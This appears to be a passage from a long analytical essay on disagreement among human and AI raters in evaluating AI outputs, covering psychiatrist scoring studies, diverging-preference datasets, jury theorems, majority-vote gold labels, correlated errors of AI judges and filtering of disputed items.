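Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists who had scored 360 chatbot replies and found that they disagreed about that reminder. The psychiatrists had trained together for 90 minutes on the scoring guide, which described each point on each scale, and had practised on other replies. Even so, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.295 for active listening, the quality they agreed on most, and 0.087 for boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. The ICCs for the two qualities that dealt directly with harm were 0.161 and 0.186.

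The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, where their scores were on average 0.602 points from their shared mean, although the paper's abstract says disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The figure was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues report that the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022). That p-value overstates the evidence if they chose the comparison after seeing the figures, because ADHD had the lowest disagreement of ten categories and suicidal thoughts the second highest. A safer conclusion, though still a worrying one, is that the psychiatrists agreed no better on the most dangerous topics than on the others.

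In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was fairly content with a reply that avoided it. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a cold but harmless reply as a failure. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances and, because the chatbot can't know these, wanted it to be explicit about its limits.

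The raters disagreed most about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, while rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. C explained that a reply deserved a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI, "and not a professional". A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

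The scoring guide contributed to this apparent conflict of standards. A reply earned a 2 if it had "no disclaimer" and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 if it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply that recommended a doctor, diagnosed nothing and never mentioned being an AI met half of each description, so C could choose 2 for the missing disclaimer and A could choose 4 for the referral.

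A team could remove this vagueness by asking three yes/no questions: whether the reply says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional care, and whether it offers a diagnosis. A and C would probably agree on nearly all the answers but would still disagree about how much a missing reminder should count against a reply. Better wording can't resolve that disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as systematic disagreement, with some raters scoring high when others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. If each of three raters gave every reply the same score, and the three raters' scores differed, alpha would be about −0.5. This is because two ratings of the same reply would never match, while two ratings drawn from the whole pool would sometimes match because they came from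 the same rater. The negative alpha is therefore consistent with C giving nearly every reply a 2, and doesn't mean that C disliked the particular replies that A liked.

Some of the other evidence for three coherent approaches is weaker. Rater C had the highest average scores on severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most danger, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. But the scoring guide reserves a 5 for replies with no foreseeable harm, so by its definitions C saw the least. If C reversed the scale, those scores are ordinary errors. Rater B remarked that raters may imagine different people receiving the same reply, so missing facts about the user probably caused part of the disagreement. Because the psychiatrists were interviewed after scoring, they may have described their approaches as more consistent than they were.

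### Would more psychiatrists help?

Jafari and colleagues claim that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve this kind of disagreement. They are right that another hundred psychiatrists wouldn't convince C that the reminder is optional. But the low ICCs are a poor argument for the claim, because the reliability of an average rises with the number of raters. If one rater has an ICC of ρ, the mean of k similar raters has a reliability of

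kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For three raters, this formula reproduces the published figures almost exactly. The last column of the table applies it to ten.

| Quality | One psychiatrist | Mean of three | Mean of ten (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.49 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 0.70 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.81 |

Jafari and colleagues count reliability of 0.75 or higher as excellent, so the average ratings of ten psychiatrists could have excellent reliability for active listening. That would mean another ten psychiatrists would arrive at nearly the same averages, though those averages would still be compromises between differing ratings.

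More raters would also show how common each standard is. With a panel of three, C's view could belong to a third of psychiatrists or to one in fifty, and a hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which. A panel with one person per approach also can't separate the approach from the person, and A, B and C differ in specialty and in experience (four, thirteen and eight years). Each of them scored every reply only once, so the study doesn't measure occasion noise.

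Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that their panel was small and present their result as an existence proof that needs replication. They also recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating. A study that did this with several psychiatrists per approach would test their explanation. If it is right, psychiatrists who share an approach should agree with each other much more than the original three did.

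### Ten reasons for diverging preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary requests, using two datasets of chatbot comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four annotators judged each pair, and each either called it a tie or chose the better reply and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the most disputed examples, so Zhang and colleagues used the full set of individual ratings.

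A pair counted as "diverging" if annotators preferred different replies, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The definition is broad, since one annotator's slight preference against three firm ones is enough. Annotators significantly preferred opposite replies less often, on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

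The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
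| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model was right to say it couldn't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer or decline | 5% | 4% |
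| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake or broken output matters | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. They inferred the causes from the text of the replies, but nearly any two replies differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees. To show that length divides people, they would need to find length differences more often in pairs where raters disagree than in pairs where they agree. The percentages also come from small samples. The team built the categories from 100 pairs per dataset, then three of them labeled 50 more from each, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

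Simple mistakes could also explain many diverging pairs. If one reply is clearly better and each of four annotators has a 10% chance of choosing the other, 34% of such pairs will have at least one dissenter. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain as mistakes, so the 11% and 15% are better evidence of real division.

Many of the style disagreements probably involve both vagueness and conflict. The words "prefer" and "helpful" don't specify how long a reply should be. A team that wants short replies can add a rule, and annotators will follow it, but some will still prefer more detail. This matters little for a company that has decided on a house style, but a public benchmark with the same rule would penalise models for suiting a large group of users.

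### Models trained and judged on divided pairs

A reward model should treat divided pairs differently from agreed ones, perhaps by giving the two replies similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 other pairs. Most were standard Bradley–Terry models, which give each reply a reward r and calculate the probability that a person prefers A to B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). One, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, instead predicted the helpfulness scores directly. The average gap between its scores for the two replies was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on the strongly divided ones.

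Zhang and colleagues describe the models as about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. That slightly exaggerates the result for this model, since 1.22 is halfway between the figures for ties and clear winners, but another test supports their description. They checked whether a small gap in reward could identify strongly divided pairs, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks above a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a small gap was no sign of division. Training on every annotator's rating instead of a combined label made little difference.

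Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each reply's reward, so it can represent a reply that is good on average but divisive. It picked the preferred reply as accurately as the standard models (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref) and raised the AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicts the share of annotators who will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Despite these gains, a team that relied on these models to find divided pairs would still miss many.

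*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness. Three people estimated how ten people would vote on each of 150 pairs of replies. A reward model's predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.802 when the prompt had a single correct answer, but at only 0.572 when it had several. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because votes on single-answer prompts tend to be lopsided, and a wider range of votes makes a high correlation easier to reach. But the model's average error was also larger on prompts with several answers, at 0.263 against 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1.

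Zhang and colleagues also tested an AI judge, using the instructions from a popular chatbot benchmark. The judge could declare a tie, and the table shows how often it picked a winner instead.

| Annotators' ratings | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly diverging | 76.0% | 65.0% |

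The judge picked a winner at least as often when raters were strongly divided over a pair as when they agreed on a winner. A benchmark that uses such a judge therefore rewards one side of a disagreement, and its users can't tell from the final score that raters disagreed.

When annotators split over whether a model should answer a harmful-sounding request or decline, the judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both replies declined, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly said they couldn't comply won 22%. A company that trains its model to refuse briefly would lose points for a policy that some annotators preferred.

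Replies that asked for clarification also did badly. On ambiguous prompts, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several possible answers and 6.94 to replies that asked the user what they meant. Zhang and colleagues then searched WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for the prompts most likely to divide people. In six of the 50 they examined, the request was underspecified and one of the models replied with a question. That reply lost in five of the six cases.

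Five or more losses in six would happen about 11% of the time by chance if each contest were a coin toss between two replies. The difference in average scores is better evidence of a preference, but it can't show that the judge is unfair without human ratings of the same replies. People may also find it annoying to be asked a question when a reply could have covered both readings. For the original ibuprofen question, a reply that explains who should avoid the drug may be as safe as one that asks about the user's kidneys, and quicker to use. The judge's preference is more troubling when there are too many possible answers to list, or when a user might act on the wrong one.

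## When a majority vote can stand for the truth

Most benchmarks settle a split item by majority vote, whatever caused the split. For the winning label to count as true, and not merely as the more popular answer, four premises have to hold:

1. The item has one correct rating.
2. Each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. The raters' errors are independent, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
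4. The panel is large enough for the errors to cancel out.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how these premises lead from a majority to the truth on yes/no questions. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, every voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the voters err independently. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes) and approaches 1. For n voters it is the sum of

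C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

Suppose five raters are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. The probability rises to 85% with 25 such raters and 98% with 101. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of five is then right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2%.

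The theorem also assumes that the raters are equally good. If a specialist who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Something like this happened with the chatbot answers on cystic fibrosis and children's infections, where medical experts found errors that most of the first readers had let through.

### Testing the premises on the ibuprofen answer

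Suppose 60% of raters picture a healthy adult and call the ibuprofen answer safe, while 40% picture someone with kidney disease and call it unsafe. Every rater is right about the patient they have in mind.

As written, the item doesn't have one correct rating. In a parallel example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Because the question is ambiguous, so is the standard for a correct answer. A team can fix this by deciding before the vote what the rating is about, for example by writing a definition of "safe". But if the team defines the correct rating as whatever the panel chooses, the panel can't be wrong, so there is nothing for the theorem to explain.

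Say the team decides that the rating is about the person who actually asked. Each rater then has a 60% chance of being right if that person is healthy and a 40% chance if they have kidney disease. The table shows how often the majority is right, and the last column assumes that 95% of users are healthy.

| Raters | User is healthy | User has kidney disease | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 59% |
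| 5 | 68% | 32% | 66% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 81% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 93% |

A larger panel is more likely to produce the label "safe", because that label follows from the more common assumption among raters. But the raters know nothing about this particular user, and adding more of them doesn't change that. The figure in the last column can never rise above 95%, the share of users who fit the common assumption. If most raters had pictured a kidney patient instead, the figure would fall towards 5% as the panel grew.

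Independence fails too. Raters who vote separately don't influence one another, but their errors are still correlated if the errors have a common cause. According to the encyclopedia, possible causes include shared evidence, shared concepts and shared working conditions, such as heat or noise. People who rate AI outputs see the same prompt and follow the same guidelines, so they all lack any information those leave out.

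Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, show how shared evidence changes Condorcet's result. In Condorcet's model, each juror receives a separate clue about whether the defendant is guilty, while in theirs, all jurors see the same evidence and differ only in how they read it. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene, every juror sees the same misleading hair. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. In the example, the bare prompt is the evidence. It suggests a healthy user, so it misleads raters whenever a kidney patient is asking.

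Raters who each gather their own evidence are closer to Condorcet's jurors. If ten fact-checkers consult ten unrelated sources about a date, each adds information and not just another opinion on the same text, though in practice they may all use the same web page.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's conclusion with the more modest one that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Their theorem allows raters to be worse than chance on some cases, as long as they are better than chance by the same margin at least as often. The ibuprofen raters are ten points above one half for 95% of users and ten points below for the rest, so they meet this condition and the last column of the table rises. That may satisfy a team that cares only about its average, but the label is almost always wrong for kidney patients, even as it improves for healthy users.

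### How large is large enough?

A team may only want to know what most people would say, for instance when choosing a chatbot's tone of voice. The correct answer is then, by definition, the more common one in the population, and a randomly chosen rater is more likely than not to give it, so two of the premises hold. The team still needs to draw enough raters and draw them independently.

On closely divided items, it can take a very large number of raters for a majority vote to reliably identify the most common answer. ChaosNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, with 100 labels each. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) quotes a pair in which the first sentence describes boats "guided by their experienced pilots" and the second says that there is a lack of experienced pilots for them. Forty-eight people chose "contradiction",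 45 chose "neutral" and 7 chose "entailment". If those are the true shares, "neutral" would finish ahead of "contradiction" in more than a third of new panels of 100 people.

Both main answers are easy to defend. Boats with experienced pilots suggest that there is no shortage, but other boats may need pilots and not have them. Of the 3,113 pairs Choi analysed, 28 ended in a tie for first place. ChaosNLI consists of pairs that had already divided an earlier panel, so ties are rarer in ordinary data. For the tied pairs, more labels would measure the division more precisely but would not remove it.

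### An expert as a coin toss

If the answer key is a majority label, even an excellent expert will lose marks on split items. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, estimate how many with a model based on a biased coin. It has three assumptions:

- The majority label is the correct answer.
- A new expert gives the majority label with probability p, the share of the panel that chose it.
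- The expert's answer to one item doesn't affect the answer to another.

The new expert's expected accuracy is then p. If three of five doctors support the label on every item, another doctor should score about 60%, however good they are. The score also varies by luck, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N) for N items. On 100 items, the chance of scoring 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000 if p = 0.6 and 99% if p = 0.9.

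Someone who flips a fair coin on every yes/no item scores about 50%, whatever p is. An expert therefore scores about 40 points higher than the coin-flipper at p = 0.9, 10 points higher at p = 0.6, and no higher at p = 0.5. The two get similar scores on a benchmark made up mostly of closely split items.

F1, a common measure for detecting a disease, is even harder on experts when the disease is rare. If m is the share of items whose majority label is "yes", the expected F1 is

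2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

An expert who labels each item correctly with probability p = 0.9 can expect an F1 of 0.90 if half the items are positive, but only 0.15 if one in a hundred is. In the second case, false positives among the many negative items outnumber the few true positives.

Adjudication doesn't escape the model, because Elangovan and colleagues count an adjudicator's decision as one more opinion.

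### Radiologists and models on the same X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists labelled 500 of the X-rays for nine findings, and three others read them separately. On average, the three agreed with the majority label 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, and 63% of the time when the five split three to two. The model predicts 60% for the split X-rays, close to the observed 63%.

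The researchers then gave the same X-rays to four AI models. The table shows the accuracy of two of them on three findings: an enlarged heart, cloudy areas in the lungs, and medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Agreement among the five | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| Enlarged heart | 4 of 5 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
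| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| Cloudy lungs | 3 of 5 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Cloudy lungs | 4 of 5 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 79% |
| Cloudy lungs | 5 of 5 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Devices | 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| Devices | 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The effect is clearest for devices. When all five radiologists agreed, the models trailed the other three radiologists by 26 points. On the X-rays that split the five, the models trailed by only 5 to 7 points, which is about the standard error for 50 X-rays. A benchmark of such X-rays would suggest the models were nearly as good as radiologists at spotting a pacemaker, even though they miss or invent devices on X-rays where every radiologist agrees.

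The gap narrowed less for other findings. For cloudy lungs it shrank from 7 points to 3 or 4, and for enlarged hearts GPT-5.1 was 8 points behind on the unanimous X-rays and 10 points behind on the split ones. Elangovan and colleagues put more weight on F1, where Gemini 3 trailed by 35 points on unanimous X-rays of the heart and led by 3 on the split ones. But only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the 35-point gap is based on very few patients.

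The four models also beat the radiologists on F1 by about 4 points on the split device X-rays, although Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were less accurate. This lead means little. Because 58% of those X-rays were positive, a program that always answered "device present" would have an F1 of 0.73, against 0.72 for the radiologists.

The coin-toss model also underestimated accuracy in some cases. It predicts 80% when four of the five agree, but the other radiologists scored 90% on devices. Small panels can explain this. If 95% of all radiologists would see a tube, one mistake among five still produces a four-to-one vote, and the panel's 80% agreement then understates how clear the X-ray is. Elangovan and colleagues assume that the observed agreement is close to the true level, but with five raters the two often differ.

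They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever the experts' own scores are low. This also applies when comparing models. On X-rays with a three-to-two vote, the older Gemini 2.5 appeared to be better than Gemini 3, but Gemini 3 scored higher on the unanimous ones.

### A system that knows more than its raters

The prediction that accuracy equals p holds only for someone who answers as another member of the panel would. Elangovan and colleagues apply it too broadly, to any classifier, human or machine. A system's accuracy could differ from p because it draws on more medical knowledge than the raters have, or because it has learned which answer they usually give.

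Suppose each of five raters is right 60% of the time, independently, and their majority becomes the gold label. That label is right 68% of the time, so a system that is always right will match it 68% of the time. A sixth rater will match it only 54% of the time, because the majority is sometimes wrong and each rater gives the wrong answer less often than the right one. The system scores higher than the rater but is still marked wrong on nearly a third of the items.

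Now suppose the raters share a misconception about these items, and each is right only 40% of the time. The perfect system matches the majority label 32% of the time, and the sixth rater still matches it 54% of the time. The system that is always correct therefore scores much worse than an ordinary rater.

A system that predicts the popular answer, with no ability to judge whether it is true, would also score 68% in the first case, and in the second it would beat the perfect system by 36 points. Elangovan and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which models reached an F1 of 67% on items where people reached 57%, and suggest that luck could explain the difference. It could, but a model that had learned to predict the consensus would also outscore people, and would do so on a test of any size.

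Some AI systems are already more accurate than some of their raters. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in which a modern AI model classified skin lesions better than readers with less than three years of experience, but worse than experts with more than ten. If a panel of junior readers decided the correct answers, some of the errors attributed to the model would be the panel's mistakes.

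### Skin conditions with several plausible diagnoses

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when a benchmark turns uncertain expert opinion into a single label. They used photographs of skin problems, each belonging to one of 419 conditions. For each case, several dermatologists each listed the conditions they thought possible, in order of likelihood.

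The usual way to combine such lists gives a condition a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The condition with the highest total becomes the gold label. In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, mostly ranking it higher. If tied conditions each get the full weight, haemangioma wins by 3.5 to 3.33, and the gold label leaves out melanoma. A model whose top three guesses included haemangioma but not melanoma would get full credit.

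Stutz and colleagues treat the lists as evidence about the answer and not as the answer itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a statistical model of how dermatologists produce their lists, including how far to trust them.
2. Use it to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities for the possible conditions, all compatible with the lists.
3. For each draw, check whether the most probable condition is among the AI model's three best guesses.
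4. Average the results.

The model that left out melanoma scored 0.70 on this case under one statistical model and 0.52 under another. Another AI model, which included both conditions, scored 1.00 and 0.99.

In at least a quarter of cases, the most probable condition differed between draws. Scores based on single labels were typically higher than the averaged scores, and a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws. When classifiers also had to name the second and third conditions, their scores fell steeply and their ranking changed.

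This is good evidence that single labels hide uncertainty, but the size of the overstatement is less certain. The adjusted scores depend on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. Nobody knows the right value for that trust, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. They had also trained the classifiers on the weighted lists, which gave the classifiers an advantage when the top entry on each list was treated as the correct answer. The averaged score also doesn't measure accuracy against the patients' true conditions. Even a biopsy might not reveal those, since doctors who examine skin tissue under a microscope agree only moderately, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025).

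Stutz and colleagues warn that with enough dermatologists, every draw would rank the same condition first and the measured uncertainty would vanish. This could happen even if that condition had only slightly more support than the next.

### AI judges on texts that divide people

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) checked whether AI models agree with people as much as people agree with each other. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models answer a yes/no question about each text, such as whether it contains moral rhetoric. The three researchers, all doctoral students, independently answered the same questions using the same written instructions.

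In the seven studies where people agreed more, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28 and the models' alphas ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the human benchmark was fairly low because the coders had no training or practice round. A trained team would probably have agreed with one another more often.

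The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. To show this, the researchers set aside one person at a time, checked whether the other two agreed, and recorded how often the models matched the person set aside.

| Studies | Other two humans agree | Other two humans disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Lower human agreement | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The right-hand column covers texts on which the other two people disagree. With only two possible answers, the person set aside must agree with one of them and so belongs to the majority. The models therefore matched a two-to-one majority about 65% of the time. The coin-toss model predicts 67% for another human, so on divisive texts the average model matched the majority about as often as a fourth coder would be expected to.

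Nakamura and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions, not from faults specific to the models. One of their tests supports this. They rewrote the instructions for the study that asked about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Human agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans. However, the same three people had seen the texts before, which may have helped them agree.

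They also conclude that label quality gives little reason to prefer careful human coders to good models. This is reasonable if quality means agreement. But when a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may allow both answers, and Nakamura and colleagues point out that agreement rates can't distinguish these cases. Agreement doesn't show that the model and the person are right either, because both may have made the same mistake.

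### The same agreement with different accuracy

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark that checks AI responses for violations of a rubric, validates its AI judge the way teams usually do. People agreed with the judge on 86.7% of comparisons and with each other on 88.9%, so the paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with one another. The figures support that conclusion, but many readers will take it to mean that the judge is about as accurate as a person and that both are usually right.

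A made-up example shows how raters can agree equally often in two cases but be less accurate in one. Suppose two people and an AI judge each answer 100 yes/no items, and each is right 92.2% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them will agree on about 86 items. Now suppose instead that 20 of the items leave out a deciding condition and all three make the same wrong assumption about it. On the other 80, each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them will again agree on about 86 items, made up of those 20 and about 66 of the rest. But each is now right on about 72 items instead of 92. Chance-corrected agreement is also the same in both cases if yes and no are equally common throughout.

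AI judges seem to share many of their errors. On *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, individual judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappas of 0.79 to 0.81, against 0.80), yet two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges contradicted the human gold label on 38 sentence pairs from one dataset. If their errors were independent, far fewer than one such pair would be expected. Some of these pairs may be hard for everyone, and the gold label may be wrong on others. Either way, the judges' unanimity is much weaker evidence than agreement among 32 independent judges would be.

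Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of ten judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, by the standard formula for the average of correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another until they accounted for the shared errors.

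A vote among AI judges can even do worse than one good judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* reports that the panel's majority matched the gold label on 68.6% of the pairs in that dataset, compared with 72.0% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that combining three judges never beat the most accurate single one. That comparison favors the single judge, because the researchers picked it using the same items they scored it on, whereas a team would have to pick its judge beforehand.

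Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. The examples are useful only if their labels come from a better source than another vote by people with the same information. For the ibuprofen item, that source could be a record of the user's kidney function.

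## Excluding split items

When a majority vote can't produce a trustworthy label, the simplest response is to leave the item out of the benchmark or the training data. Nvidia, for example, left the most disputed examples out of the original release of HelpSteer2 and out of HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Clear items and coin flips

In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argued for exclusion using a simple model in which every item is either easy or hard. All raters agree on the easy items. On a hard item, each rater independently chooses a rating at random, possibly with a bias towards one they favour, so the item's gold label is a matter of chance. They had seen similar behaviour in an earlier study of metaphor, where people withdrew some of their own labels when asked again four to eight weeks later.

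Hard items make comparisons between systems unfair. Suppose a test has R hard items, and systems A and B each match the coin-flip label half the time. On each hard item, A gains a point on B with probability 1/4, loses a point with probability 1/4, and otherwise ties. Their score difference on these items has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(R/2). If 300 of 1,000 items are hard, the standard deviation is 12.2 items, so one of two equally good systems could easily lead by up to 24 items, or 2.4 percentage points.

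Hard items also make real differences look smaller. If A gets 90% of the easy items right and B gets 80%, they are 10 points apart on the 700 easy items but only 7 on the whole test.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman warn that on a test of 900 items, 125 of them hard, a lead of 35 items could be luck. Their figure comes from a bound that holds for any distribution. The normal approximation, which works well for 125 coin flips, gives a smaller figure of about 16.

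### What a filter leaves behind

A team can't see which items are hard, so it infers this from disagreement, but raters who are guessing sometimes agree by chance. Suppose raters always agree on 700 of 1,000 yes/no items and answer the other 300 at random, and the team keeps every item on which three raters agree. Three raters guessing at random give the same answer a quarter of the time, so about 75 of the hard items remain, nearly 10% of the 775 items kept. The filter removes fewer hard items if raters lean towards one answer on them, as the right-hand columns show.

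| Raters who must agree | Hard items kept, raters split 50–50 | Share of kept set | Hard items kept, raters split 80–20 | Share of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 18% | 204 | 23% |
| 3 | 75 | 10% | 156 | 18% |
| 5 | 19 | 3% | 98 | 12% |
| 10 | under 1 | 0.1% | 32 | 4% |

A team can use the same reasoning to estimate how many coin flips its filter has missed. If two raters label 1,000 items and disagree on 100, there were probably about 200 coin flips, and the other 100 are among the 900 agreements. Allowing for chance, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put the upper limit at 125, or 13.8% of the kept set, with 95% confidence. Cohen's kappa for those two raters would be 0.8, which most researchers consider good. If five raters all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa could be as low as 0.52, yet no more than 5% of the 660 should be coin flips. A dataset with mediocre agreement can therefore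 contain a cleaner subset than one with high agreement.

Real raters also make mistakes on clear items, which the model leaves out, so requiring more raters to agree excludes more of those items. If each rater gets 5% of them wrong, requiring three raters to agree excludes about 100 of the 700 clear items, and requiring ten to agree excludes about 280.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, generated pairs of customer-service conversations, telling an AI agent to behave better in one than in the other, for example by being friendlier. Two AI judges then rejected any pair where they preferred the conversation meant to be worse. In a sample of 150 pairs, the intended label matched the majority of three people 73% of the time before filtering and 85% after it.

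Those percentages correspond to 110 of 150 pairs before the filter and 88 of 104 after it. The filter removed 46 pairs, including 22 where people had agreed with the intended label. The second judge rejected ten pairs that the first had accepted, and people had agreed with the label on eight of those, a higher share than among the removed pairs overall.

Coin-flip arithmetic also assumes that the raters err independently. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of programming tasks, keeps a task only if three AI judges all consider its description adequate. AI judges make many of the same errors, so three of them will probably let through more bad tasks than three independent people would.

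### Hard items in training data

Training on hard items can also make a model get easy items wrong. *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) defines "hard case bias" as the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong for this reason.

This can happen, for example, when the items are points on a line and the model has to learn a cutoff. The easy "no" items are to the left of zero and the easy "yes" items are to the right. A cluster of hard items is a little to the right of zero, with a few easy "yes" items in the gap. If the coin flips happen to give the cluster more noes than yeses, the cutoff that makes the fewest training errors is beyond the cluster, and the model will get the easy items in the gap wrong. Careless slips scattered evenly along the line are less harmful because they don't pull the cutoff in one direction.

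For a model that minimises its training errors, the worst damage hard items can do shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of items in the dataset. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, the model could still get about 1% of easy items wrong. For the voted perceptron, a popular algorithm at the time, one arrangement of hard items does the same damage however large the dataset is, although the proof simplifies how the algorithm behaves. These are worst cases, and they don't show how often real hard items are arranged this badly.

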